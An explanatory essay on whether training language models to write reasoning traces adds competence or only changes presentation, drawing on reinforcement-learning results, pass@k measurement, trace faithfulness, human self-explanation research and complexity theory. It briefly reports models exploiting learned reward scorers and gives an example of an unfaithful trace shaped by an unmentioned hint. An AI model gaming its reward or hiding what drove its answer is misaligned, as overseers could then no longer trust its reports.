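# Does training models to produce explicit reasoning change their competence or only their presentation?

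## The question and the ways to measure an answer

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. When asked a question, a model can answer immediately or write out some working first. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. For example, if the question is "A shop has 3 boxes of 4 pens and 5 loose pens. How many pens is that?", the trace might be "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17", after which the model answers 17.

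At first, people got reasoning traces by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train models to write them, and scores on mathematics, programming and science problems rise, sometimes by a lot. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition. Researchers disagree about what such a rise means. The training may have added competence, so that the model can solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) could not. It may have made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Or it may mostly have changed presentation, meaning the form and wording of what the model writes, while the model actually reaches its answers by a process that the text doesn't show.

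It is reasonable to expect written reasoning to affect what a model can do, because a model performs a limited amount of computation for each token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that a single pass through the network therefore cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, whereas a model that writes down partial results and reads them back can continue for as many steps as it needs. A reasoning trace could serve this purpose, but whether a particular trace does so has to be tested by experiment.

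### Two ways to train a model to write reasoning

Imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning on traces, uses problems that already have traces and answers. It adjusts the model so that each token of the given text becomes more probable after the tokens before it. The traces can come from people, a stronger model or the model itself.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried the last of these early on. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write its own reasoning for thousands of problems. They kept the traces that ended in the right answer, without checking the reasoning itself, and trained the original model on them. They then had the improved model write new traces and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there,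 then removed the hint and trained on the result as though the model had worked it out unaided.

The model trained with the loop scored 89.5% on adding numbers of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without traces. The first model wrote out its carrying during the test and the second answered immediately, so the 13-point gap could come from something the first model learned or simply from having room to write.

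Outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains a model without giving it reasoning traces to learn from. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the simplest version of its system, this way, with 16 attempts per question. The rule that turns rewards into adjustments to the model comes from the company's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and one step of it is short enough to do by hand.

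Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Every token of an attempt, in the trace as well as the answer, then receives that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. Other parts of the formula limit the size of each update and how far the model can drift from a reference copy. If only 1 of the 8 attempts had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If none had been right, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

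This calculation does not use the steps. An attempt at the pen problem that runs "3 × 4 = 11, 11 + 5 = 17" contains two errors that cancel, and in the group above it would get +1.73 on every token, including the errors. An attempt that runs "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 18" would get −0.58 on every token, including the correct multiplication. Over many attempts, training should still favor sound steps, since they lead to right answers more often than errors do. But this is a pressure toward steps that help, and as Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, it does not force the trace to be a correct derivation of the answer.

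DeepSeek rewarded a few things besides the answer. It rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the designated tags. It also rewarded the later R1 for the share of words in its trace that belonged to the target language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese. This language reward was strictly for presentation, and it made performance slightly worse. Developers can also reward individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* used a second model to score each step, which worked better than scoring whole outputs. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for R1-Zero because it had found that models come to exploit them in large-scale training.

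Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the labels "imitation" and "reinforcement learning" do not determine whether training creates a capability or draws out an existing one. Imitating a stronger model's traces can introduce solutions that the student would hardly ever have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make rare solutions common. The methods also overlap. Zelikman and colleagues noted that their filter, which discards every trace with a wrong answer, approximates a reward for right answers.

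### What "can solve" means

Whether training has added competence depends on the conditions the model is tested under. It might have to answer directly, with no reasoning text first, or it might get one attempt with a reasoning trace, or many attempts of which only one has to succeed.

Many current models have a "no-think mode" that resembles direct answering but does not guarantee it. In this mode, the software closes the model's separate reasoning block before the model begins, but the model can still write out its steps in the reply. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B in this mode with outcome-based reinforcement learning, and its average reply grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200.

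Their result also shows that whether a gain counts as new depends on what it is compared with. Accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43% in no-think mode, but before any of this training, the same model scored 74% with its reasoning block open. The improvement in no-think mode is real and large, but it doesn't show that the model can do more than it already could with a full trace.

For many attempts the usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. When k is large, researchers call this share coverage. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all the problems. In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the standard estimate: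 draw n attempts (at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With 16 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 4, it comes to C(14, 4) / C(16, 4) = 1001 / 1820 = 0.55, so pass@4 is 45%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into the simpler formula would give 41%, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues show to be biased.

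Repeated attempts can make a model much more likely to solve a problem at least once. One programming problem shown by Chen and colleagues had a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, 100 attempts give about a 39% chance of at least one correct program.

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. The trained model solves half of the problems in 80% of attempts and never solves the other half.

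| Tries (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |
| 256 | about 100% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 14 tries. A user who wants one answer will correctly report that training made the model eight times better. A user who can easily check answers, and so can use 256 tries, will also be correct in reporting that training halved what the model could do. These numbers are exaggerated, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models do catch up at large k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve, since its two ends can move in opposite directions.

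Neither end of the curve should be called "true" competence. When k is large, guessing can raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems on average if it had 256 tries at each. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts. If that share is one half, the invented base model covers no problems and the trained model covers half of them.

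"Could not solve before" is also hard to apply literally, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in principle the base model could always have written the solution. Li and Liu therefore define a model's reach as what it can practically produce with a finite amount of sampling and search. This seems the only workable choice, though it means that a solution can be out of reach at 10 tries and within reach at 1,000.

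### Three views, and the tests that divide them

On the view that training builds ability, learning to write reasoning traces enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. The human parallel is a student who explains each step of a textbook solution to herself and learns more than the textbook states.

On the view that training selects existing ability, the base model already produced the successful solutions occasionally, and training made them frequent. The gain in reliability is useful, but a user could have got the same solutions by sampling the base model repeatedly and checking the answers.

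If the reasoning trace is a separate layer, training teaches the model to produce text that looks like reasoning, while the answer comes largely from computation that the text does not describe. Accuracy could still rise, because the hidden computation may have improved or because the extra tokens may help for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

Each of these views can be right about different models, or about different problems for the same model. But they make different predictions, which three tests can distinguish.

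One test is to remove the reasoning trace and have the model answer directly. Any gain from training that remains must lie in what the model can do without writing, which is consistent with both the building view and the separate-layer view. If the gain disappears, the model needed the extra text, but it may not have needed the text's meaning.

Another test measures transfer, which is improvement on tasks that differ from those in training. Transfer is near when the difference is small, as when a model trained on problems of up to 15 operations improves on problems of 20. It is far when the tasks share little beyond a need to reason, as when training on mathematics helps with a legal question. If training builds an ability, the model should improve on other tasks that require it, whereas selection should help only on tasks the base model already sometimes solved. If the trace is a separate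 layer, its style may well transfer to more tasks than any gain in accuracy does.

The remaining test is to edit or delete the written steps and see whether the answer changes. The answer should change with the steps under the building and selection views, at least in their usual forms, but mostly stay the same under the separate-layer view.

### Validity, dependence and faithfulness

Results from the editing test are easy to over-interpret because people use "real reasoning" to mean several different properties. Trace validity is whether the written steps correctly derive the answer. Trace dependence is whether changing or removing the steps changes the answer. Faithfulness is whether the trace accurately describes what determined the answer. The pen problem is enough to show the difference between these properties.

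Suppose the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17" and answers 17. The trace is valid, which anyone can check without knowing anything about the model. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, an experimenter cuts the trace off after the multiplication, changes the 12 to 13 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 18, the answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 17, either it corrected the error or it got the answer from somewhere other than the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes dependence and independence as two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and one direct.

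The experimenter then adds a remark to the question: "A colleague thinks it's 18." The model writes "3 × 4 = 13, 13 + 5 = 18" and answers 18. This trace is invalid, but the answer does depend on it, because the model answers 17 if the experimenter changes the 13 back to 12. The trace is also unfaithful, because the colleague's remark caused the multiplication error and the trace doesn't mention the remark.

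A model that is merely bad at multiplication, by contrast, might write "3 × 4 = 11, 11 + 5 = 16" and answer 16. The trace is faithful because it shows how the model reached its answer, and the answer depends on the trace, but both are wrong.

Nwadike and colleagues define faithfulness much as above and propose the editing test as a simple way to check for it. The test gives good evidence against faithfulness when the answer ignores every edit. But as the colleague's remark shows, an answer that follows the edits shows only that the trace affected the answer, and something the trace doesn't mention may have shaped the trace itself.

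Validity is the easiest of these properties to measure when a program can check the steps. Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school problems in which every quantity has a known definition. Their checker tests whether each step uses the right quantities and whether the arithmetic is correct. In one example, two different quantities both equal 21, and a step that uses the wrong one fails even though the arithmetic is unaffected. A trace that fails this check is not a correct derivation, but they note that the failure does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

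## What explaining to oneself does for human learners

Psychologists call it self-explanation when students explain to themselves, while studying, why a step or a fact holds. They have tested its effects in dozens of experiments. In most of them, students explain while they study and later take a test without being asked to explain anything. If they do better than students who studied without explaining, they have probably retained something from explaining.

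### Solving problems without learning from them

Part of this research grew out of doubt about how much people learn from practice. Around 1980, the Australian psychologist John Sweller and two research students asked undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. To get from 15 to 16, for example, they could multiply to get 45 and then subtract. Longer problems required repeating this pair of moves several times, so the solution was always to alternate. Sweller (2016) recalls in *Story of a Research Program* that the undergraduates solved almost all of the problems, but very few noticed the alternation.

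Sweller's explanation was that people solve unfamiliar problems by comparing where they are with where they want to be, choosing a move that narrows the gap, and repeating. They must keep the current state, the goal, the gap and the possible moves in mind at once. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, is small, and he argued that the search uses it up. The solver reaches the answer but has no capacity left to notice what the solutions have in common.

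If that is right, students might learn more from reading solutions than from searching for them. A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) includes one about a box with 3 red balls and 2 white ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back, and the problem is to find the probability that the first is red and the second is white. In the solution, 3 of the 5 balls are red, so the chance of drawing red first is 3/5. That leaves 4 balls, 2 of them white, so the chance of then drawing white is 2/4. Multiplying the two gives 3/10.

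Sweller and Cooper (1985) tested the idea in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, using problems in which students rearrange an equation. The first of their five experiments compared Year 9, Year 11 and university mathematics students. The more experienced students remembered equations better and could more easily tell apart equations that look alike but need different solutions. In the other four experiments, some students studied worked examples and others solved conventional problems. Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and students who had studied examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his reading notes, reports that they took about half as long and made about a fifth as many errors when both groups studied for the same amount of time.

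This effect was large, but it appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that their students had learned a few specific patterns, and that general rules might come only after much more practice on a wider range of problems.

The effect also depended on how the examples were laid out. When Sweller's group moved on to geometry and physics, worked examples did no better than practice, and it took the group several years to see why. If a geometry solution mentions "Angle ABC", the student has to find that angle on the diagram while remembering the sentence, which uses up the working memory that the example was supposed to free. Worked examples regained their advantage once the researchers wrote each statement next to the relevant part of the diagram.

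Unaided practice may be a weak comparison. *The worked-example effect* describes two experiments with a stronger one, in which a computer tutor supported students as they solved problems. Students reached a similar level of skill and understanding in less time when the tutor also included worked examples and gradually removed the solved steps.

Worked examples also stop helping as the learner improves. Atkinson and colleagues say they help most early on, when a learner is still solving new problems by analogy with old ones. Fast, automatic performance comes from practice. Slava Kalyuga, working with Sweller and others, found that learners who already know the material may do better by solving problems than by studying examples, because reading through steps they don't need loads working memory.

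### What good students add to an example

A worked example usually leaves out the reasons for some steps. The ball problem's solution drops from 5 balls to 4 without explanation. In a physics example, the student might have to treat a knot in some strings as "the body", with no explanation of why it is the knot and not the weight hanging from it.

In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) looked at what students do about these gaps. Eight college students studied Newtonian mechanics from four chapters of a textbook, according to *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a follow-up report on the study. After reading the prose, they talked through three worked examples, saying as much or as little as they liked, and then solved end-of-chapter problems.

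The researchers split the students by their scores on those problems. The four better students averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example, while the four weaker ones averaged 46% and had given 2.8. The better students' explanations tended to state the conditions under which a step applies. For the knot, a student might explain that the strings all pull on this point and it isn't moving, so the pulls must cancel, which gives an equation.

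Later analysis of the same students supports the idea that such additions matter. VanLehn, Jones and Chi estimated that the textbook stated only 50–60% of the rules needed for problems like these, so students had to work out the rest. When VanLehn and Jones sorted the errors by type, they found that students who had explained a lot made significantly fewer errors caused by lacking a rule, but not significantly fewer of any other type.

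But the study had only eight students, and it can't establish cause, because a student who already understands forces will have more to say about an example and will also score higher. Other researchers found the same correlation in computer programming and algebra word problems, which makes a fluke less likely, but prior knowledge could still explain it.

### Prompting students to explain

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking some students to explain, whether or not they would have done so on their own. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) used this approach in a study of 24 eighth graders, who read a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen students read the passage one sentence at a time and explained each sentence aloud. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked them what some part of the system was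 for. The other ten read the passage twice, with no prompts.

All the students answered questions before and after reading the passage. The easiest questions, such as what hemoglobin transports, could be answered from a single sentence. The harder ones had answers that the passage never stated. For example, the passage said that valves stop blood from flowing backward, and one question was why the vein from the lungs to the heart doesn't have a valve. To answer, a student had to work out that this vein is close to the heart, so the blood in it is still under enough pressure to keep moving forward.

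The prompted students gained 32 percentage points overall, and the unprompted students gained 22. On the harder questions, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The researchers also used what each student said and drew to reconstruct how the student thought blood moves. The correct picture has two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, both passing through the heart. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended with the most complete version of this picture, compared with 2 of 9 unprompted students (excluding one who had it from the start).

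Within the prompted group, the four students who explained most made 87 inferences on average and gained 33 points on the harder questions, while four who explained little made 29 inferences and gained 17 points. This comparison has the same weakness as the physics study, since nobody assigned students to explain a lot or a little. But the five prompted students with the highest scores on a standard achievement test and the five with the lowest both gained about 30 points, so explaining doesn't seem to benefit only strong students.

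Study time is a more serious problem. The prompted students averaged 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage, and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. Some students needed a second session to finish reading, at least a week after the first, and spreading study over time improves memory by itself. The questions about what each part was for are also a problem, because many of the harder test questions depended on knowing that. Some of the 10-point advantage may therefore come from extra time, or from hints about what mattered. With only 24 students, the experiment can't separate these.

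### How an explanation could build skill

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the ball problem is enough to illustrate two of them.

The simplest explanation is that the learner fills in what the example left out. A student who asks why there are now 4 balls will realize that the first ball is still out of the box. She now knows to take one off the total only if the ball stays out. If a later problem puts the ball back, she'll keep the total at 5 and multiply 3/5 by 2/5 to get 6/25. A student who only copied the procedure will probably write 2/4 again.

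This fits what Chi and colleagues found when they traced where students' inferences came from. About 41% of the inferences combined the current sentence with earlier ones, and 30% combined it with everyday knowledge. Students who explained the most also made more connections between different topics, such as the structure of the heart and the blood vessels. On average, 17 of their 51 links were between topics, compared with 3 of 21 for students who explained little.

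Explaining can also expose a conflict between what a learner believes and what a text says. Before reading, one student believed that blood went from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart, he explained that it must go back there to be pumped again, which immediately corrected his belief. Chi and colleagues think it matters that he was explaining one sentence at a time. They contrast him with another student, who had read about how blood clots and held two complete accounts of healing that he had never compared. He gave the textbook account, with platelets and a scab, when asked how a cut heals, but when asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it.

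A wrong explanation isn't necessarily harmful. About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong in both the physics and biology studies, and Chi and colleagues found the same pattern of results after excluding them. They suggest that saying a mistaken idea aloud may even help, since the next sentence of the text can then contradict it. This only works if the learner then receives correct information. Robert Siegler asked 5-year-olds either to explain correct answers or to explain their own answers before finding out whether they were right. The children who explained correct answers solved many more problems afterward. Those who explained their own answers, which were often wrong, spent much of the time justifying mistakes and did no better than children who explained nothing.

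Another proposal is that explaining directs attention to the structure of a problem and away from its surface. In the ball problem, whether the ball goes back is part of the structure, while the colors are surface details. Some evidence for this comes from elementary-school children solving problems like 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many answer 15 or 20 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to add. In one experiment, some children had to explain why a correct answer was right and why a common wrong answer was wrong. They did better than the others on new kinds of problems, both immediately and two weeks later. Yet their explanations rarely gave a reason and were mostly vague or descriptions of a procedure, so explaining can improve a learner's skill even when the explanations are poor.

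Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that the search for structure can hinder learning. People who explained while learning categories looked for broad patterns, and they overgeneralized when a pattern had exceptions, which made the categories harder to learn. This is good evidence that explaining changes what people learn, because a general boost in effort or attention should not have made their learning worse.

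Freeing working memory is the mechanism that fits least well with the others. It explains why reading a solution can work better than searching for one, but explaining the solution uses some of the freed memory. Whether explaining is worth the added load should depend on how much capacity the learner has left.

### How large the gains are

To combine experiments that used different tests, researchers convert each result to a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups, with a small correction for sample size:

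g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (mean of explainers − mean of others) / standard deviation

where N is the total number of learners. With 24 learners the correction is 0.966, and with several hundred it hardly matters. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the explainers average 5.5 points more, g is about 0.55. For scores that follow a bell curve, this means that the average explainer does better than about 71% of the comparison group.

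The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. A meta-analysis of 69 comparisons, covering 5,917 learners, found an average benefit of g = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65) from prompting or telling learners to explain. About 90% of the studies assigned learners to groups at random. The benefit appeared in most school subjects and at every level of schooling, though it varied a good deal from study to study.

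In the pooled studies, the average effect was 0.72 where the explainers had spent longer studying and 0.41 where both groups had spent about the same time. The difference was not statistically significant, and most studies didn't report time properly. Still, 0.41 is the safer figure, because extra study time may account for part of the 0.72.

Comparing explanation with extra practice is a stricter test than comparing it with less study time. In one study, some children spent time explaining while others spent that time on additional equals-sign problems. The explainers kept only a modest advantage, and only on some parts of the test.

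A separate meta-analysis covered only mathematics and distinguished three outcomes: carrying out a known procedure, understanding the concepts behind it, and adapting it to new kinds of problems.

| Outcome | Effect right after study | Effect after a week to a month |
|---|---|---|
| Known procedures | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting to new problems | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The gain on new problems is the largest, as one would expect if explaining attaches conditions to steps, and it is the only one that clearly lasted. But only nine experiments included a delayed test, and the broader set of 69 comparisons showed no reliable difference between gains on transfer and on simple recall. Only seven of the mathematics experiments took place in classrooms, and neither of the effects that the researchers could estimate there, 0.38 for procedures and 0.15 for concepts, was statistically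 significant.

### When explaining adds little, or gets in the way

If explaining to oneself works by supplying missing information, a teacher could supply that information instead. The pooled comparisons suggest that supplying information accounts for part of the benefit. Learners who explained the material to themselves beat those who received no explanation by 0.67, but beat those who received a ready-made one by only 0.35. In mathematics, the few studies that compared self-explanation with ready-made explanations found that students learned about the same amount either way. Once an experimenter had taught children what the equals sign means, prompting them to explain produced no further gain.

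Still, 0.35 is above zero, so producing the explanation seems to help beyond the information in it. Schworm and Renkl found that students who could only explain for themselves learned more than students who could also call up a ready-made explanation. They argued that having the ready-made explanation available made students try less hard.

Combining explanation with worked examples has given less encouraging results. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) pooled 181 effects from 55 studies and found that worked examples improved performance by an average of g = 0.48. The benefit was smaller when the examples came with prompts to explain them.

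There are several plausible reasons. Explaining takes time, so a student with a fixed period gets through fewer examples. It also takes up working memory, which the example was supposed to free. Students may also explain poorly. In the mathematics meta-analysis, prompts improved conceptual understanding more when students had training in explaining or could fill in a partly written explanation. Finally, a prompt can draw attention away from other important material. In a study of tax law, prompts about the underlying principles led students to write more detailed explanations but do fewer calculations, and they ended up worse at the procedures.

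Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that may differ in more than their prompts. Experiments that randomly assign students to explain or not are better evidence about explaining itself, and among the 69 comparisons, those that used worked examples did show a benefit. Overall, the evidence suggests that explaining usually helps moderately when the learner has something to work out and is able to do so.

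### Testing a model in the same way

These experiments can provide evidence about learning because the test comes later. If students also explained during the test, a higher score might only mean that explaining helps people answer questions. Chi and colleagues had a related problem because they let students look back at the passage during the test. The students who had explained most looked back for 2 questions on average, and those who had explained little looked back for 11. Excluding the looked-up answers increased the difference between the two groups' gains from 11 points to 22.

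An equivalent experiment on models would train two copies of the same base model on the same problems, one with reasoning traces and one with answers only. It would then test both copies under both conditions:

| | Answers directly | Writes a trace first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers only | A | B |
| Trained on traces | C | D |

Comparing C with A shows what the model learned from the traces that it can use without writing out its reasoning. Comparing D with B shows whether training on traces helps when both models can write out their reasoning. Comparing D with A, as Zelikman and colleagues did with addition, mixes the two effects.

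The problem of study time also arises with models. A trace contains many more tokens than an answer, so the model trained on traces gets more text from each problem. A fair experiment would give the model trained only on answers additional problems, as researchers did with the children. It could also train a third copy on traces from a stronger model, which would resemble giving students a ready-made explanation.

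The analogy fails in some important ways, though. A student who explains a sentence remembers the conclusion she draws, but usually not her exact words. Imitation training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the exact words more probable. The model may learn the underlying idea, because that helps it predict the words, but it may also learn little besides the wording. Also, the student who was wrong about the lungs corrected himself at the next sentence, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning can reinforce errors that cancel out, as in the pen problem.

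The tests for students and models aren't quite equivalent either. Even without being prompted to explain, a student can think silently for as long as the test allows, but a model that has to answer directly can't. A student who fails the later test has probably not learned the material, whereas a model that fails when answering directly may have learned a method that it can only carry out in writing.

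## The case that training on written reasoning builds new ability

A method that a model can carry out only in writing is still an ability, and there are mathematical reasons to think that some problems require such a method. Writing lets a model compute more than it can in a single pass, and training on written steps can teach it things it would hardly ever learn from answers alone. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models gain abilities this way, and researchers have mostly used small artificial tasks, where they know exactly what a model could do before training.

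### What written tokens add

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32. Each layer handles all the tokens at the same time, so a longer problem gets more computation in total. But some computations have to happen one after another, and the maximum number of these sequential steps in one pass is the same for every problem. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input for another pass through all the layers. After 100 written tokens, the chain of sequential steps can be about 100 times as long.

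Suppose a puzzle lists 1,000 swaps among five cups and asks for the final order. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time, while a model that answers directly has to work out the final order within its fixed number of layers.

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources they need. Its class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside this class.

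The benefit of written reasoning depends on its length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer stays within a class close to TC0. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can do anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input, including tracking the cups. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) reports that with a polynomial number of steps (one that grows as a fixed power of the length), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

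*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In the paper's experiments on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as combining a long series of rearrangements, written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for transformers with few layers.

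These results don't prove that a transformer needs writing to solve the cups problem, because that conclusion depends on the conjecture that TC0 excludes such problems. Complexity theorists generally believe the conjecture, but it still appears to be open in December 2026. The argument doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in October. One version of the result needs no conjecture. If a transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, without written steps it can only solve problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 excludes parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

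Theorems of this kind concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can be uninformative about inputs of ordinary size. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme example. OpenAI's model found an algorithm for a family of logic problems that is faster than the hypothesis allowed once inputs are large enough. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. A 32-layer transformer may likewise handle a short list of swaps in one pass, and the theorems don't give the length at which it will start to fail.

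These results are also about whether suitable weights exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that they did not study whether training would find them. Any transformer that writes out its working gets the extra computation, including a base model asked to do so. The theory therefore explains why writing helps, but we need a further argument to show that *training* on written reasoning adds anything.

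### Why parity is easier to learn step by step

Parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, provides such an argument. A running parity is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 otherwise. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last one is the answer. A model can compute the next running parity from just the current one and the next bit.

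Now suppose each example has 30 bits, the answer is the parity of 10 of them, always in the same positions, and the learner has to discover which 10. There are about 30 million possible sets. A learner that sees only the inputs and final answers can't tell a nearly correct set from a bad one. The parity of nine of the ten bits matches the answer only half the time, the same as for a set containing none of them, because the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. Neural networks learn through small changes that each reduce the error slightly, but in this problem almost no small change reduces it.

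Showing the learner the running parity after each bit that counts makes the task easy. The first running parity always equals the first of the ten bits, so the learner can find that bit by checking which of the 30 bits matches it in each of several examples. Once the learner knows that bit, it can use the second running parity to find the next one in the same way. Finding all ten takes at most 30 + 29 + ... + 21 = 255 comparisons, instead of a search through 30 million sets.

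In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer needs a very large number of training updates to learn parity without intermediate parities, but only one if it is trained on them and given the correct earlier steps during training. Kaiyue Wen, Huaqing Zhang and colleagues showed in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) that written steps reduce the number of examples needed from exponential to polynomial. This holds even when the network is large enough to represent the function without writing anything, so in their setting the steps help by making the function learnable.

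This is close to what worked examples do for students, but someone who already knows which bits count has to supply the running parities. Outcome-based reinforcement learning helps much less, because a model that wrote out the running parities of the wrong bits would get the reward half the time, whichever wrong bits it chose.

The proofs therefore support imitation training on correct traces. They also concern new inputs to the same function, with the same ten bits. In experiments that test models beyond their training problems, reinforcement learning has done better.

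### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

A model that knows two operations separately may not be able to perform one on the result of the other. If training on such combinations also improves performance on combinations the model has never seen, the model has learned more than a set of answers. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 functions that change a string of characters, each given a meaningless name so that the model couldn't guess the function from its name. For example, func_16 removes immediate repeats, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each character in angle quotes, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", while the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»", because the added quotes leave no immediate repeats to remove.

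The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B the individual functions. They showed it the definitions while it wrote solutions, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on them with the definitions removed. They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other. During this stage, the model saw only the functions' names.

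Reinforcement learning on single functions raised a model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model applied functions in sequence and made errors independently, it would solve about 81% of two-function problems and 73% of three-function problems. It actually scored below 25% on two functions and close to zero on three or more. Accumulating small errors was therefore not its main problem.

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although training had included neither type. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify the failures on three-function problems. Before this training, more than half of the responses ignored how the functions were combined, for example by working out only one of them. Afterward, none did, and most of the remaining failures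 were mistakes in applying a single function.

On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the model it was trained from shrank as the number of tries increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on standard benchmarks. On harder problems, the lead grew. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024 tries. This pattern is hard to explain if training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

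The gain also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. A model that had the same string training but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

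### Why reinforcement learning did better than imitation

Yuan and colleagues also trained another copy of the model on the same two-function problems by having it imitate its own successful attempts, much as Zelikman and colleagues had done. This copy solved only 15% of new two-function problems, compared with 64% for the copy trained with reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6% of three-function problems.

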